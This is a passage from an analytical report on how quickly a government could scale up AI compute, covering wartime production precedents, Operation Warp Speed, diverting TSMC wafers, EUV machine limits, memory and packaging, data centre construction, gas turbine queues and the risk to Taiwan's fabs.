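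Field's results are compatible with Ilzetzki's, because Ilzetzki studies individual aircraft plants while Field studies manufacturing as a whole. For example, a worker who produces $100 worth of cars a day might move to an aircraft plant and produce $60 worth of aircraft a day at first and $80 worth a year later. Productivity at the plant would have risen by a third, but the worker would still produce 20% less than she did before the move.

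A government in a hurry might accept that loss, as the US government did because it wanted bombers more than cars. Field's argument matters more for the cost of mobilisation than for its speed, but it also suggests that a converted factory is unlikely to match an experienced one straight away. If AI hardware changed quickly, some of the skill workers gained on one product would be of little use on the next.

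### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Companies normally wait for trial results before they manufacture a vaccine on a large scale, because a failed trial would leave them with useless stock. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the vaccine companies started large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still running.

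The government made this possible by taking on much of the financial risk. Between March and November 2020 it awarded about $12.8 billion to six companies for vaccine development and an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Moderna received payments as it reached milestones, whether or not regulators had authorised its vaccine. The vaccine's price was $12.25 a dose, plus a $3 bonus if Moderna obtained authorisation by the end of January 2021. Pfizer took no development money, and the government agreed to pay it $19.50 a dose only after authorisation and delivery. Pfizer's vaccine was still the first that US regulators authorised, so a guaranteed buyer was apparently enough for a large company with its own factories.

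Warp Speed relied mostly on existing plants. Moderna, for example, used the factories of the contract manufacturers Lonza, Catalent and Baxter, while Pfizer expanded its own sites. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction to add capacity, and the Defense Department lent 16 staff to two factories that had not yet hired enough people for quality control.

All six vaccines received priority ratings, and by December 2020 officials had also placed ratings on 18 supply contracts. Most of the companies told GAO that the ratings helped them get materials without interruption. But global demand was high, and one factory reported waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had previously shipped within a week. By March 2021 the ratings were starting to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen, one of the six companies, warned that they could also encourage firms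 to stockpile supplies. Health officials said global demand was the main cause of the shortages. As at Oak Ridge, priority ratings could not increase the supply.

US regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after Warp Speed began, and Moderna's a week later. Janssen's followed on 27 February 2021. Deliveries were slower than planned. By 31 January companies had released 63.7 million doses, 21% of the government's goal of 300 million. Releases averaged 8 million doses a week until mid-February, then rose to 24 million a week. The total reached 226 million on 29 March and at that pace would have passed 300 million about three weeks later, 11 months after the launch.

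The government also ordered many doses that it could not use at the time, in case other vaccines failed. AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi had contracts for 500 million of the 1.2 billion doses on order by April 2021, but none of their vaccines had US authorisation. Sanofi had delayed large-scale production because of its early trial results.

### Comparing growth rates

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares how quickly several industries grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The figures show how many times larger output became each year.

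| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× |

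In the cases they consider most comparable to robots, the growth multiple was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high after the shock as before. Quarterly AI chip sales, measured in computing power, are already growing about 2.5-fold a year, close to the wartime growth of American fighters. If a government could raise this multiple by the same ratio, sales would grow 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After two years, quarterly sales would be two to five times as high as without the programme.

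That calculation is probably too optimistic for chips. Rising private demand since 2023 has already given chip makers the kind of shock that the war gave aircraft makers, so their 2.5-fold growth is already faster than a normal peacetime rate. Some of that growth also comes from better chips rather than more chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips than in the previous quarter, but Epoch AI finds that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. A government could order more chips, but that would do little to improve the next design or bring it forward.

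Denain and Rivière's own results for robots also show why historical growth rates need checking against physical limits. Extrapolating from past demand shocks, they estimated that production could reach 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, three years after a hypothetical shock. When they looked at factories and components instead, they considered 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The main obstacle was the supply of precision gears for the robots' joints.

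### Which conditions hold for AI chips

Wartime industries could draw on workers and factories that could switch to new products. The United States still had many unemployed people in 1940, but Ilzetzki notes that it was close to full employment by the end of 1941. After that, much of the extra capacity had to come from civilian production. Car factories could switch to tanks and aircraft parts because these products all need metalworking and assembly. Converting a factory can still be much quicker than building one. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a US car plant takes 6 to 10 months, compared with two years or more for a new factory in most Western countries.

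There is much less spare manufacturing capacity for AI chips. Car factories cannot make them, and the fabs with the most advanced equipment are already busy making AI and phone processors. A government could switch some phone chip production to AI chips, but any further increase would have to wait for new fabs. Denain and Rivière are fairly optimistic about robot gears partly because gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres and do not need clean rooms, whereas chip makers work in nanometres. Ukrainian drone makers could start in small workshops, but advanced chips require purpose-built factories.

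A settled design is easier to achieve for chips. Once a chip enters production, a fab can make millions of copies, and software updates can change how customers use them without changing the production line. However, a faster chip usually appears within a year or two. A programme that kept to one design would avoid the kind of disruption Ford suffered with the B-24, but it would give up the extra computing power of the newer model. That might be a good trade in a short programme, but it would probably be a bad one over five years.

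Governments could ration some inputs by sending memory chips, packaging capacity and electrical equipment to AI data centres first, which would make phone and laptop makers wait. This would work best within a country's own borders. Even for vaccines, GAO found that US manufacturers relied on a few mainly foreign sources for some raw materials, and an explosion at one foreign plant forced production to move to another country. AI chips depend on fabs in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands, so the United States could not secure its supply without those governments' cooperation. If it lost access to Taiwan's fabs, rationing would help only a little. The United States faced a similar problem with natural rubber in 1942 and needed about two years to build a replacement industry, even though the product was far easier to make than an advanced chip.

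## How fast chip output could rise

Switching production lines from phone and computer chips to AI chips would raise AI chip output only modestly, because AI already uses so much of the most advanced capacity. New fabs would add more, but they need machines that only one company makes.

### From wafer to server

An AI processor starts as a disc of silicon, called a wafer. Machines at a chip factory add and remove layers of material in thousands of steps and print the circuit patterns with light. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a wafer on a 3-nanometre process goes through about 70 rounds of printing, about 20 of which need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI.

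The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, dominates the market. Contract manufacturers then build the tested chips into servers.

| Step | Timing | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | About 16 weeks before the chip ships | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind |
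| HBM | At least 8 weeks before | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | About 8 weeks before | TSMC, with some work at ASE, Amkor and Intel |
| Testing | Between packaging and shipment | TSMC and the packaging companies |
| Server assembly | After shipment | Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta |

On these timings, a wafer would take about four months to become a shipped chip, and probably longer, because the wafer spends months in the fab. Assembling and installing servers would add more time. Diversion is therefore faster than building a fab, but it would still take months.

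### Shulman's case for diversion

Carl Shulman argued in June 2023 that redirecting existing fabs could raise AI chip output more than tenfold. He was discussing whether the industry could make enough chips for a $100 billion training run, and pointed out in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that Nvidia had accounted for only about 7.5% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and that most of that revenue was not for AI chips. He thought new fabs would become necessary only as training runs approached a trillion dollars.

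Revenue is a rough guide to how much production fabs can switch to AI chips. Part of TSMC's revenue came from older processes that could not make the best AI chips, so the room for growth was smaller than 7.5% suggests. But Nvidia's share included gaming chips, so AI's own share was lower. Nvidia had no trouble getting more wafers at the time. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC's 5-nanometre lines, which also made the H100, were less than 70% full because PC and phone sales were weak.

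### The ceiling on diversion

The most that diversion can achieve depends on the share of suitable wafers that AI already uses. If existing fabs can make W suitable wafers a year and AI uses a share s of them, AI gets sW. Taking every other customer's wafers would raise that to W, so:

maximum multiple of AI output = W ÷ sW = 1/s

A government would probably not stop all production of phones and computers. If it diverted a fraction d of the other customers' wafers to AI chips, AI chip output would be 1 + d(1 − s)/s times its current level, where s is the share of wafers already used for AI chips.

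*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) gives the best estimate of s for 2026. It models TSMC's 3-nanometre (N3) lines and estimates that AI processors, the general-purpose processors beside them and their networking chips will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025.

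| Year and wafers counted | AI share (s) | Output if AI took everything | Output if AI took a quarter of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 3 to 5 nm | 12% | 8.3× | 2.8× |
| 2026, N3 only | 60% | 1.7× | 1.17× |
| 2027, N3 only (forecast) | 86% | 1.16× | 1.04× |

The table exaggerates how quickly the ceiling fell, because the 2025 figure covers a wider range of wafers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their main AI chips to N3 at about the same time, which crowds those lines and somewhat eases demand on the older ones. In 2026, Nvidia will still ship more Blackwell chips, which use a 4-nanometre process, than Rubin chips, its new N3 product. A government willing to keep buying Blackwell could use those older lines too, and would probably have more room than the N3 figures suggest.

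Even so, much of the diversion that Shulman described has already happened through the market. AI companies have outbid phone makers for wafers, and TSMC gives them priority because their chips are larger and sell for more. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projects that Nvidia will provide about 22% of TSMC's revenue in 2026, triple its 2021 share and ahead of Apple at 18%. TSMC's total revenue has also grown. Shulman put it at over $50 billion a year, but it reached $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

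Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up, but his own firm's figures suggest that phones still have some. Chiam and colleagues at the firm expect smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculate that a quarter of those could make about 0.7 million Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin data centres needs 55,000 N3 wafers. At that rate, a quarter of the smartphone wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts, and all of them about 8.

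Diverting TSMC's N3 wafers from phone chips to AI chips is fairly simple because both are already made on that process. Moving an AI chip to Samsung or Intel is much harder because it takes years to get a design working on a new process, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out. Spare production lines at those companies would therefore be little use to a programme that had not prepared designs in advance.

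Older fabs might also supply some chips. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked whether 7-nanometre lines could make up the shortfall, since Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as a recent chip. Dylan Patel replied that this comparison understates the gap, because AI models run across many chips and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. He said Blackwell could be about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, Hopper, at running some large models, although it has only two or three times the FLOP/s. A new 7-nanometre design could recover some, but not all, of that loss. He still thought companies might turn to the older fabs if they became desperate enough for compute.

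### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs memory and packaging as well as a processor, so the scarcest of these limits output. Epoch AI estimates that four AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, so diverting the rest to them would increase their supply by at most about 11%. A government couldn't get more by diverting memory from phones and laptops, because they don't contain HBM.

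A government could instead divert the factories that make ordinary memory, or DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of this year's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But HBM uses three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would yield only 20% to 27% more HBM, and only if memory makers had enough equipment to stack and test it.

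Memory makers have little reason to switch from ordinary memory to HBM, because ordinary memory is now so expensive that it earns them about as much or more. AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary memory, and Nvidia's next processor for controlling its AI chips comes with three times as much of it as the previous model. Some of the memory taken from phones would therefore be used in AI servers as ordinary memory.

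Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It eased because packaging is much simpler to expand than chipmaking. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The AI designers still use at least 80% of that capacity, and TSMC plans it around the number of N3 wafers it expects to make. A sudden increase in wafers would therefore require more packaging, but ASE, Amkor and Intel could provide some of it.

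If a government diverted a quarter of consumer production, it could get about 17% more N3 wafers for AI and 20% to 27% more HBM. That would allow roughly a sixth more of the newest AI chips, provided packaging kept up. At their current growth rate, AI chip sales rise by that much in about two months. Even taking every N3 wafer would add only as much as about seven months of market growth, and there would not be enough HBM for the extra chips.

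### Building new fabs

TSMC can't install many more machines because it has run out of space in its clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. It is running its N3 lines beyond their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and moving some production steps to other fabs, but these measures add little. Patel says that when Google urgently asked for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026 and said a substantial increase would have to wait until 2027.

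TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. The company planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, but he expected the investment to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The significant increase would come in 2028 and 2029, according to Stratechery.

Epoch AI gives a longer estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge fab, because it includes the time needed to get permits and reach good output. It estimates that construction took around three years for TSMC's Arizona fab and about two and a half years on average for US fabs between 2010 and 2020. TSMC was somewhat quicker in Kumamoto, Japan, where it began building in April 2022 and started mass production in December 2024. The Kumamoto fab makes older and simpler chips, so its timeline is only a rough guide for a leading-edge fab.

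Refitting an existing fab for more advanced chips takes about two years. Equipment delivery takes 12 to 18 months of that, which leaves 6 to 12 months to install the equipment and raise the yield, or the share of chips that work. Engineers raise the yield by making wafers, finding the faults and adjusting hundreds of settings, then waiting for the next batch. TSMC also plans to stop production at two fabs that make chips on small, outdated wafers and use the space to support its advanced lines, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

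Part of today's shortage comes from decisions TSMC made several years ago. Its capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, while demand for AI chips was rising rapidly, then rose to $40.9 billion in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). Most of a fab's costs come before it sells anything, so a fab without enough orders would lose a lot of money. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real and had spent months questioning customers about it.

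Stratechery argues that TSMC will take bigger risks only if Samsung or Intel threatens to win its customers. A government could also take on the risk itself, as the US government did for vaccine makers under Operation Warp Speed. If it promised to buy a new fab's output for several years, TSMC could build without worrying whether private demand would last. The government would have to make this guarantee years before it needed the chips. A guarantee signed in early 2023 might have relieved the shortage of 2026, while one signed now would mostly affect supply from about 2029.

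### The supply of EUV machines

Every leading-edge fab needs EUV lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Patel estimates that ASML makes about 70 a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. He expects the supply of these machines to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029.

His calculation starts with the wafers needed to fill one gigawatt of data centres with Rubin chips. They comprise 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so:

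passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of new chips a year. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines, and ASML's planned deliveries would bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could support 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

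ASML would find it hard to speed up production because its suppliers are so specialised. Each machine needs a light source from San Diego that hits each droplet of molten tin with a laser three times. It also needs about 18 very precise mirrors, mostly from the German company Zeiss, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people make them. The two moving stages that hold the wafer and the pattern have to stay aligned to within about a nanometre. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months.

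Paying more for ASML's machines would hardly affect the cost of AI. The three and a half machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and its chips cost about $50 billion. Even if ASML tripled its prices, the total would rise by only about 5%. The main difficulty would be making enough mirrors and training enough technicians.

Even if a mobilisation doubled ASML's output in 2029 and 2030, chipmakers would have only about 190 more machines at the end of 2030 than Patel expects, an increase of about 27%.

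The limit may be less firm than Patel's figures imply. He says that ASML and its suppliers have not tried to expand as fast as they could, because they don't believe the highest forecasts of demand. His forecast of about 100 machines therefore reflects commercial caution as well as technical difficulty. He also leaves out improvements to the machines, although ASML is working to double the power of its light source. Chipmakers can also save some EUV passes by changing their processes, as TSMC did when it replaced the first version of N3 with one that needed far fewer EUV layers.

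### Which delays a government could shorten

Shulman thought money could also speed up construction. If a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars could do work worth nearly $10 million a year, he argued, buyers could pay ten times as much to get a fab built sooner. The extra money would help most with delays caused by paperwork, financing or ordinary working hours. A government could issue permits in weeks, pay for construction around the clock and order equipment before the building was ready. It could also move its own projects to the front of ASML's queue, though this would take machines from another fab's order.

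Extra money would help less with work that depends on experience. Zeiss would have to train more mirror makers before it could produce many more mirrors, and its experts would have to take time away from production to teach them. Fabs would have a similar problem with process engineers. More engineers could study a yield problem, but each batch of test wafers would still take months to finish.

If a programme began in January 2027, these estimates suggest roughly the following dates:

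| Measure | First extra chips | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Divert N3 wafers from phones | Mid-2027 or later | Processing and packaging |
| Refit an existing fab | Early 2029 | Equipment delivery and yield |
| Build a fab on a site with permits | 2029 to 2030 | Construction and equipment |
| Build a fab from scratch | 2031 to early 2032 | Permits, construction and yield |

Memory would be scarce throughout this period. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027, and SK Hynix's chief expects it to last through 2030. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. Because companies are already offering money, a government would need to offer something they could not, such as faster permits or protection against a collapse in prices.

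Patel says that Elon Musk wants his Terafab project to make a million wafers a month, which no company has reached on a single process. That would be twelve million wafers a year, about three and a half times the world's 2025 output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. If each wafer needed 20 EUV passes, Terafab would require about 400 EUV machines. That is more than all the world's chipmakers have now, and ASML would need nearly six years to make that many at its current rate.

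*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) counts Terafab among the announced projects with investment already under way. Even if construction started in 2026 and went as quickly as TSMC's, the first chips would not appear until 2028 or 2029. A much smaller Terafab could still be useful to a government by giving equipment makers a new customer and adding a source of chips outside Taiwan. But it would draw on the same limited supply of EUV machines as other fabs, so until ASML expanded production, much of its output would replace chips that those fabs would have made.

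### The risk to Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could lead the United States to mobilise while cutting off most of the chips it needed. TSMC makes most of its advanced wafers on the island, and Chinese missiles could easily destroy the fabs even without an invasion, according to Stratechery. A successful American programme could also endanger its own chip supply. If only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, Stratechery warns, China's best strategy might be to put TSMC out of action.

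TSMC's Arizona fab would not immediately be able to supply finished chips on its own. In January 2026 TSMC was still sending the chips it made there to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Packaging plants are easier to set up outside Taiwan than fabs, but until Amkor, Intel or another company had enough suitable packaging capacity in America, finished wafers could pile up in Arizona.

If the world's stock of AI compute were on course to triple in a year, as it did in 2025, and a war stopped 90% of chip deliveries, the stock would rise by only 20%. The world would end the year with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. The loss might take a few months to appear because some chips would already be on their way to customers.

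Replacing TSMC's fabs would take longer than the four to five years that a new leading-edge fab normally needs. If half of the world's EUV machines were in Taiwan, ASML would need about two years of its present output to replace them. Samsung and Intel also rely on Taiwanese suppliers. The greatest loss might be the engineers who know how to get good yields from TSMC's processes. If they could not leave Taiwan, recovery might take a decade or more.

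Some advanced production would survive elsewhere. Intel and Samsung both had products made on 2-nanometre processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But they don't have nearly enough capacity to replace TSMC, and Nvidia and Google would need to redesign their chips to use their factories. For the first few years of such a war, an AI programme would have to rely mainly on chips already in data centres.

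## How fast data centres and power supply could be built

A new AI chip cannot be used until it has a building, electricity, cooling and a network connection. Companies have been racing to provide these since 2023, with so much money that their construction times show roughly how fast money alone can get data centres built. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, well above NASA's share of GDP at the height of Apollo. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 had a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak electricity demand.

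### Construction times at the largest sites

xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, took 122 days to build in 2024. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* describes a 300-megawatt site finished in that time, but this was its later size. Colossus had about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, and an eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers needed about 130 megawatts. xAI took until February 2025 to double the number of chips.

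Quartz (2026) relayed a projection by Epoch AI that its much larger successor, Colossus 2, would reach a gigawatt within 12 months, the fastest of five such sites. It seems to have taken between 13 and 18 months, counting from Epoch AI's first record of the site in February 2025. In April 2026 it had 560,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 660 megawatts with cooling. In September 2026 the servers alone could draw about 946 megawatts, or about 1.3 gigawatts with cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave the 946-megawatt figure in early November.

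| Site | Work under way by | First AI chips running by | Server power, November 2026 | Planned server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 2024 | August 2024 | About 300 MW for the whole site | – |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 (early November estimate) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 2024 | September 2025 | 824 MW | 824 MW |
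| Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | January 2028 (forecast) | 0 | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

The Abilene data centre, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, took a little over two years to reach its full size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) shows its capacity rising from 421 to 824 megawatts within five days in the autumn of 2026. Half of that increase was a correction to an earlier estimate. The rest appeared on 1 November, the date Epoch AI had forecast in June, so it may not reflect a new observation.

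Meta's Hyperion is taking longer to open, with about three years of construction before its first phase is ready. Epoch AI now expects Meta to complete the site in 2028, earlier than the late 2029 or 2030 it forecast in 2025.

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that companies could build gigawatt data centres in two years or less, counting from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun on the land. A government starting from nothing would also need time to find a site, obtain permits and order equipment, and some equipment now takes longer to arrive than the data centre takes to build. Epoch AI's power figures are also estimates, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

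The largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3-fold growth a year), while the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year). These rates imply that each megawatt supports about 40% more computing power every year, mainly because of better chips. A programme with a fixed power supply could therefore still gain computing power by replacing its chips, if it could get new ones.

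### What the fastest builders did differently

xAI saved time on Colossus 1 by using a closed Electrolux appliance factory, which already had walls, a roof and road access. SoftBank is doing something similar for OpenAI in Lordstown, Ohio, where a former Foxconn plant already has a substation, the equipment that connects a large customer to the grid. Existing buildings help less with very large sites. Epoch AI expects Lordstown to have no more than 0.3 gigawatts.

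For Colossus 2, xAI also avoided waiting for the grid to supply all its power. It installed seven gas turbines about six miles away that could supply 245 megawatts, with room to grow to more than a gigawatt. At Abilene, the developers chose to start on on-site gas turbines and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. This lets the first buildings earn money while the utility finishes its lines.

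Building in phases helps for the same reason. Developers can fit out one hall while they pour concrete for the next. xAI also started Colossus 2 before it had secured all the funding. A state could do the same and accept the risk of an unfinished site, much as Groves let construction run ahead of design at Oak Ridge.

Private developers expect to rely even more on their own power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) examined more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 megawatts and found that the developers of the largest plan to build and run power systems entirely separate from the grid.

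### What a gigawatt site needs

A developer first needs land with access to power lines or a gas pipeline, then permits and a building. Electricity reaches the site at high voltage, and transformers step it down in stages to a level that servers can use. Cooling equipment removes the heat that the servers produce. Fibre-optic cables link the chips, which have to exchange results constantly when they work on the same training run. Developers can do much of this work in parallel, so construction time depends more on the longest single delay than on the sum of all the delays.

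| Part | Lead time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months, or open-ended where there is opposition | Applying before the money is in place |
| Building | 1 to 2 years | Reusing a factory |
| Grid connection | From months to many years, depending on the place | Using a site with a substation |
| Large gas turbines, new order | About 4 to 5 years | Taking another buyer's slot |
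| Gas plant around the turbines | About 3 years | Working around the clock |
| Large transformers | Commonly 2 years or more | Taking another buyer's order |
| Cooling, racks and network | About 5 months after the roof is on | Fitting out hall by hall |
| Chips | About 6 months in 2025, longer when factories are full | Priority over other buyers |

Epoch AI normally assumes that installing cooling, racks and network in a finished building takes five months. A developer has to order the cooling machinery before that work starts.

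A lack of transformers could delay a site that has everything else it needs, and manufacturers build the large ones to order. Makers of grid equipment and gas turbines are partly sold out for years, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026). The American manufacturer GE Vernova bought the transformer company Prolec in February 2026, but does not expect its investments in Prolec's factories to raise output substantially until 2028. Unlike a chip factory, a transformer factory does not depend on a single supplier's machines, so a government could probably expand production in a few years if it promised to buy the output.

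### The queue for gas turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the market for large gas turbines. GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts under contract in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Firm orders made up 53 gigawatts and reserved production slots the other 63. Jaffe (2026) puts Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi's at 35 gigawatts for large turbines. Mitsubishi Power's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa cited five-year delivery times in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

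GE Vernova aimed to produce turbines at a rate of 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, and plans to reach 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). At 20 gigawatts a year, its July contracts alone would take almost six years to fill. The queue has since lengthened. By December the company was selling slots for 2030 to 2032, and its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected it to be sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026).

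But Strazik doesn't think turbines are usually the main delay. He told investors that many customers had chosen a 2030 slot over a 2029 one because they would not be ready earlier. A gas project takes about three years from its start, he said, and construction, permits and fuel often hold it up more than the turbine does, according to Industrial Info Resources.

Even a rich private buyer can wait more than a year for equipment. SoftBank ordered just under 8 gigawatts of it for one site in Ohio and had paid more than half of the contract price by December 2026, but GE Vernova will ship most of the order in 2028 and 2029.

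A government's main advantage would be that it could move to the front of this queue. At a rate of 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova would produce eight gigawatts of turbines in less than five months, so a programme with priority could get the turbines for a very large site fairly soon. Every turbine it took would delay another customer, such as a utility replacing an old power station or a foreign government that had paid a deposit. The government would still have to build the plant around the turbines.

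### Egypt's gas programme

Egypt provides the best precedent for building gas plants quickly on a large scale. The German company Siemens and two Egyptian contractors built three plants there with a combined capacity of 14.4 gigawatts. Siemens says construction took about 28 months, but three years passed between the contract in June 2015 and the opening ceremony in July 2018. Berg and Ho cite the programme as evidence that a government can greatly speed up the building of gas-fired plants.

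Egypt bought its turbines before the pandemic, when world demand for gas-fired capacity was about a third of today's 100 gigawatts a year, so it avoided the five-year queue that a programme starting now would face. A government with priority over other buyers might avoid the queue too. Even without a queue, Egypt took three years from contract to completion, which is close to Strazik's estimate for an ordinary project, but it built 14.4 gigawatts in that time. This suggests that an emergency programme could build many plants at once but would do less to shorten the time each one takes.

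### Four routes to several gigawatts

Waiting for the grid is usually the cheapest route, but the developer does not control the connection date. In Texas, large customers had to provide financial security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter the 2026 connection study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If chips lose their value evenly over four years, a developer that had already bought them would lose about $7.5 billion for each year of waiting.

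On-site gas power costs more but can still save money overall. In 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that the generating equipment for 7.4 gigawatts would cost about $8 billion, or $1.1 billion a gigawatt. GE Vernova's prices for new gas contracts then rose by 10% to 20% during 2026. Even at three times the 2025 estimate, a plant would cost less than half of what a year's delay would waste in idle chips, so money is not the main obstacle. An isolated site also needs a secure gas supply and spare generators for breakdowns, and its exhaust can provoke opposition from nearby residents.

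Taking power from existing customers would be the quickest route if transmission lines could carry it. Berg and Ho calculate that bringing planned sites at Abilene and at Homer City, Pennsylvania, up to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's, though their own inputs give closer to 2.6% for Texas (4 gigawatts out of 155). They point to nuclear, coal and gas plants within about 250 miles of Abilene, but do not estimate how much power the lines could carry from those plants to the data centre. Losing a few per cent of supply might go unnoticed in spring, but could cause blackouts during a heatwave unless factories or other data centres cut their use.

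Spreading one training run over several sites avoids the need for several gigawatts in one place. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. Sending these changes between sites slows training. For a model with a trillion parameters, the changes take up 16 terabits at two bytes per parameter. A link of 10 terabits a second would need 1.6 seconds to send them and as long again to receive the combined result, adding about a tenth to a training step of 30 seconds. At one terabit a second, the exchange would take 32 seconds and more than double the length of the step. Exchanging changes only every 50 steps would bring the delay below a second per step, but the copies would diverge between exchanges and the model might learn less from the same amount of compute.

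The five largest sites in late November 2026 together had 4.4 gigawatts of server power and about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, 3.3 times the computing power of Colossus 2 alone. Each has a different owner, and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, also uses different chips from the others, which are mostly Nvidia-based. A single training run might therefore have to leave out Amazon's site. The other four would still provide about 4 million H100-equivalents without any new power stations.

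| Route | Likely time to several gigawatts | Main cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the grid | Several years | Idle chips | Others set the date |
| On-site gas | About 3 years with priority, longer without it | $1 billion to $3 billion a gigawatt | Turbines, fuel supply, local pollution |
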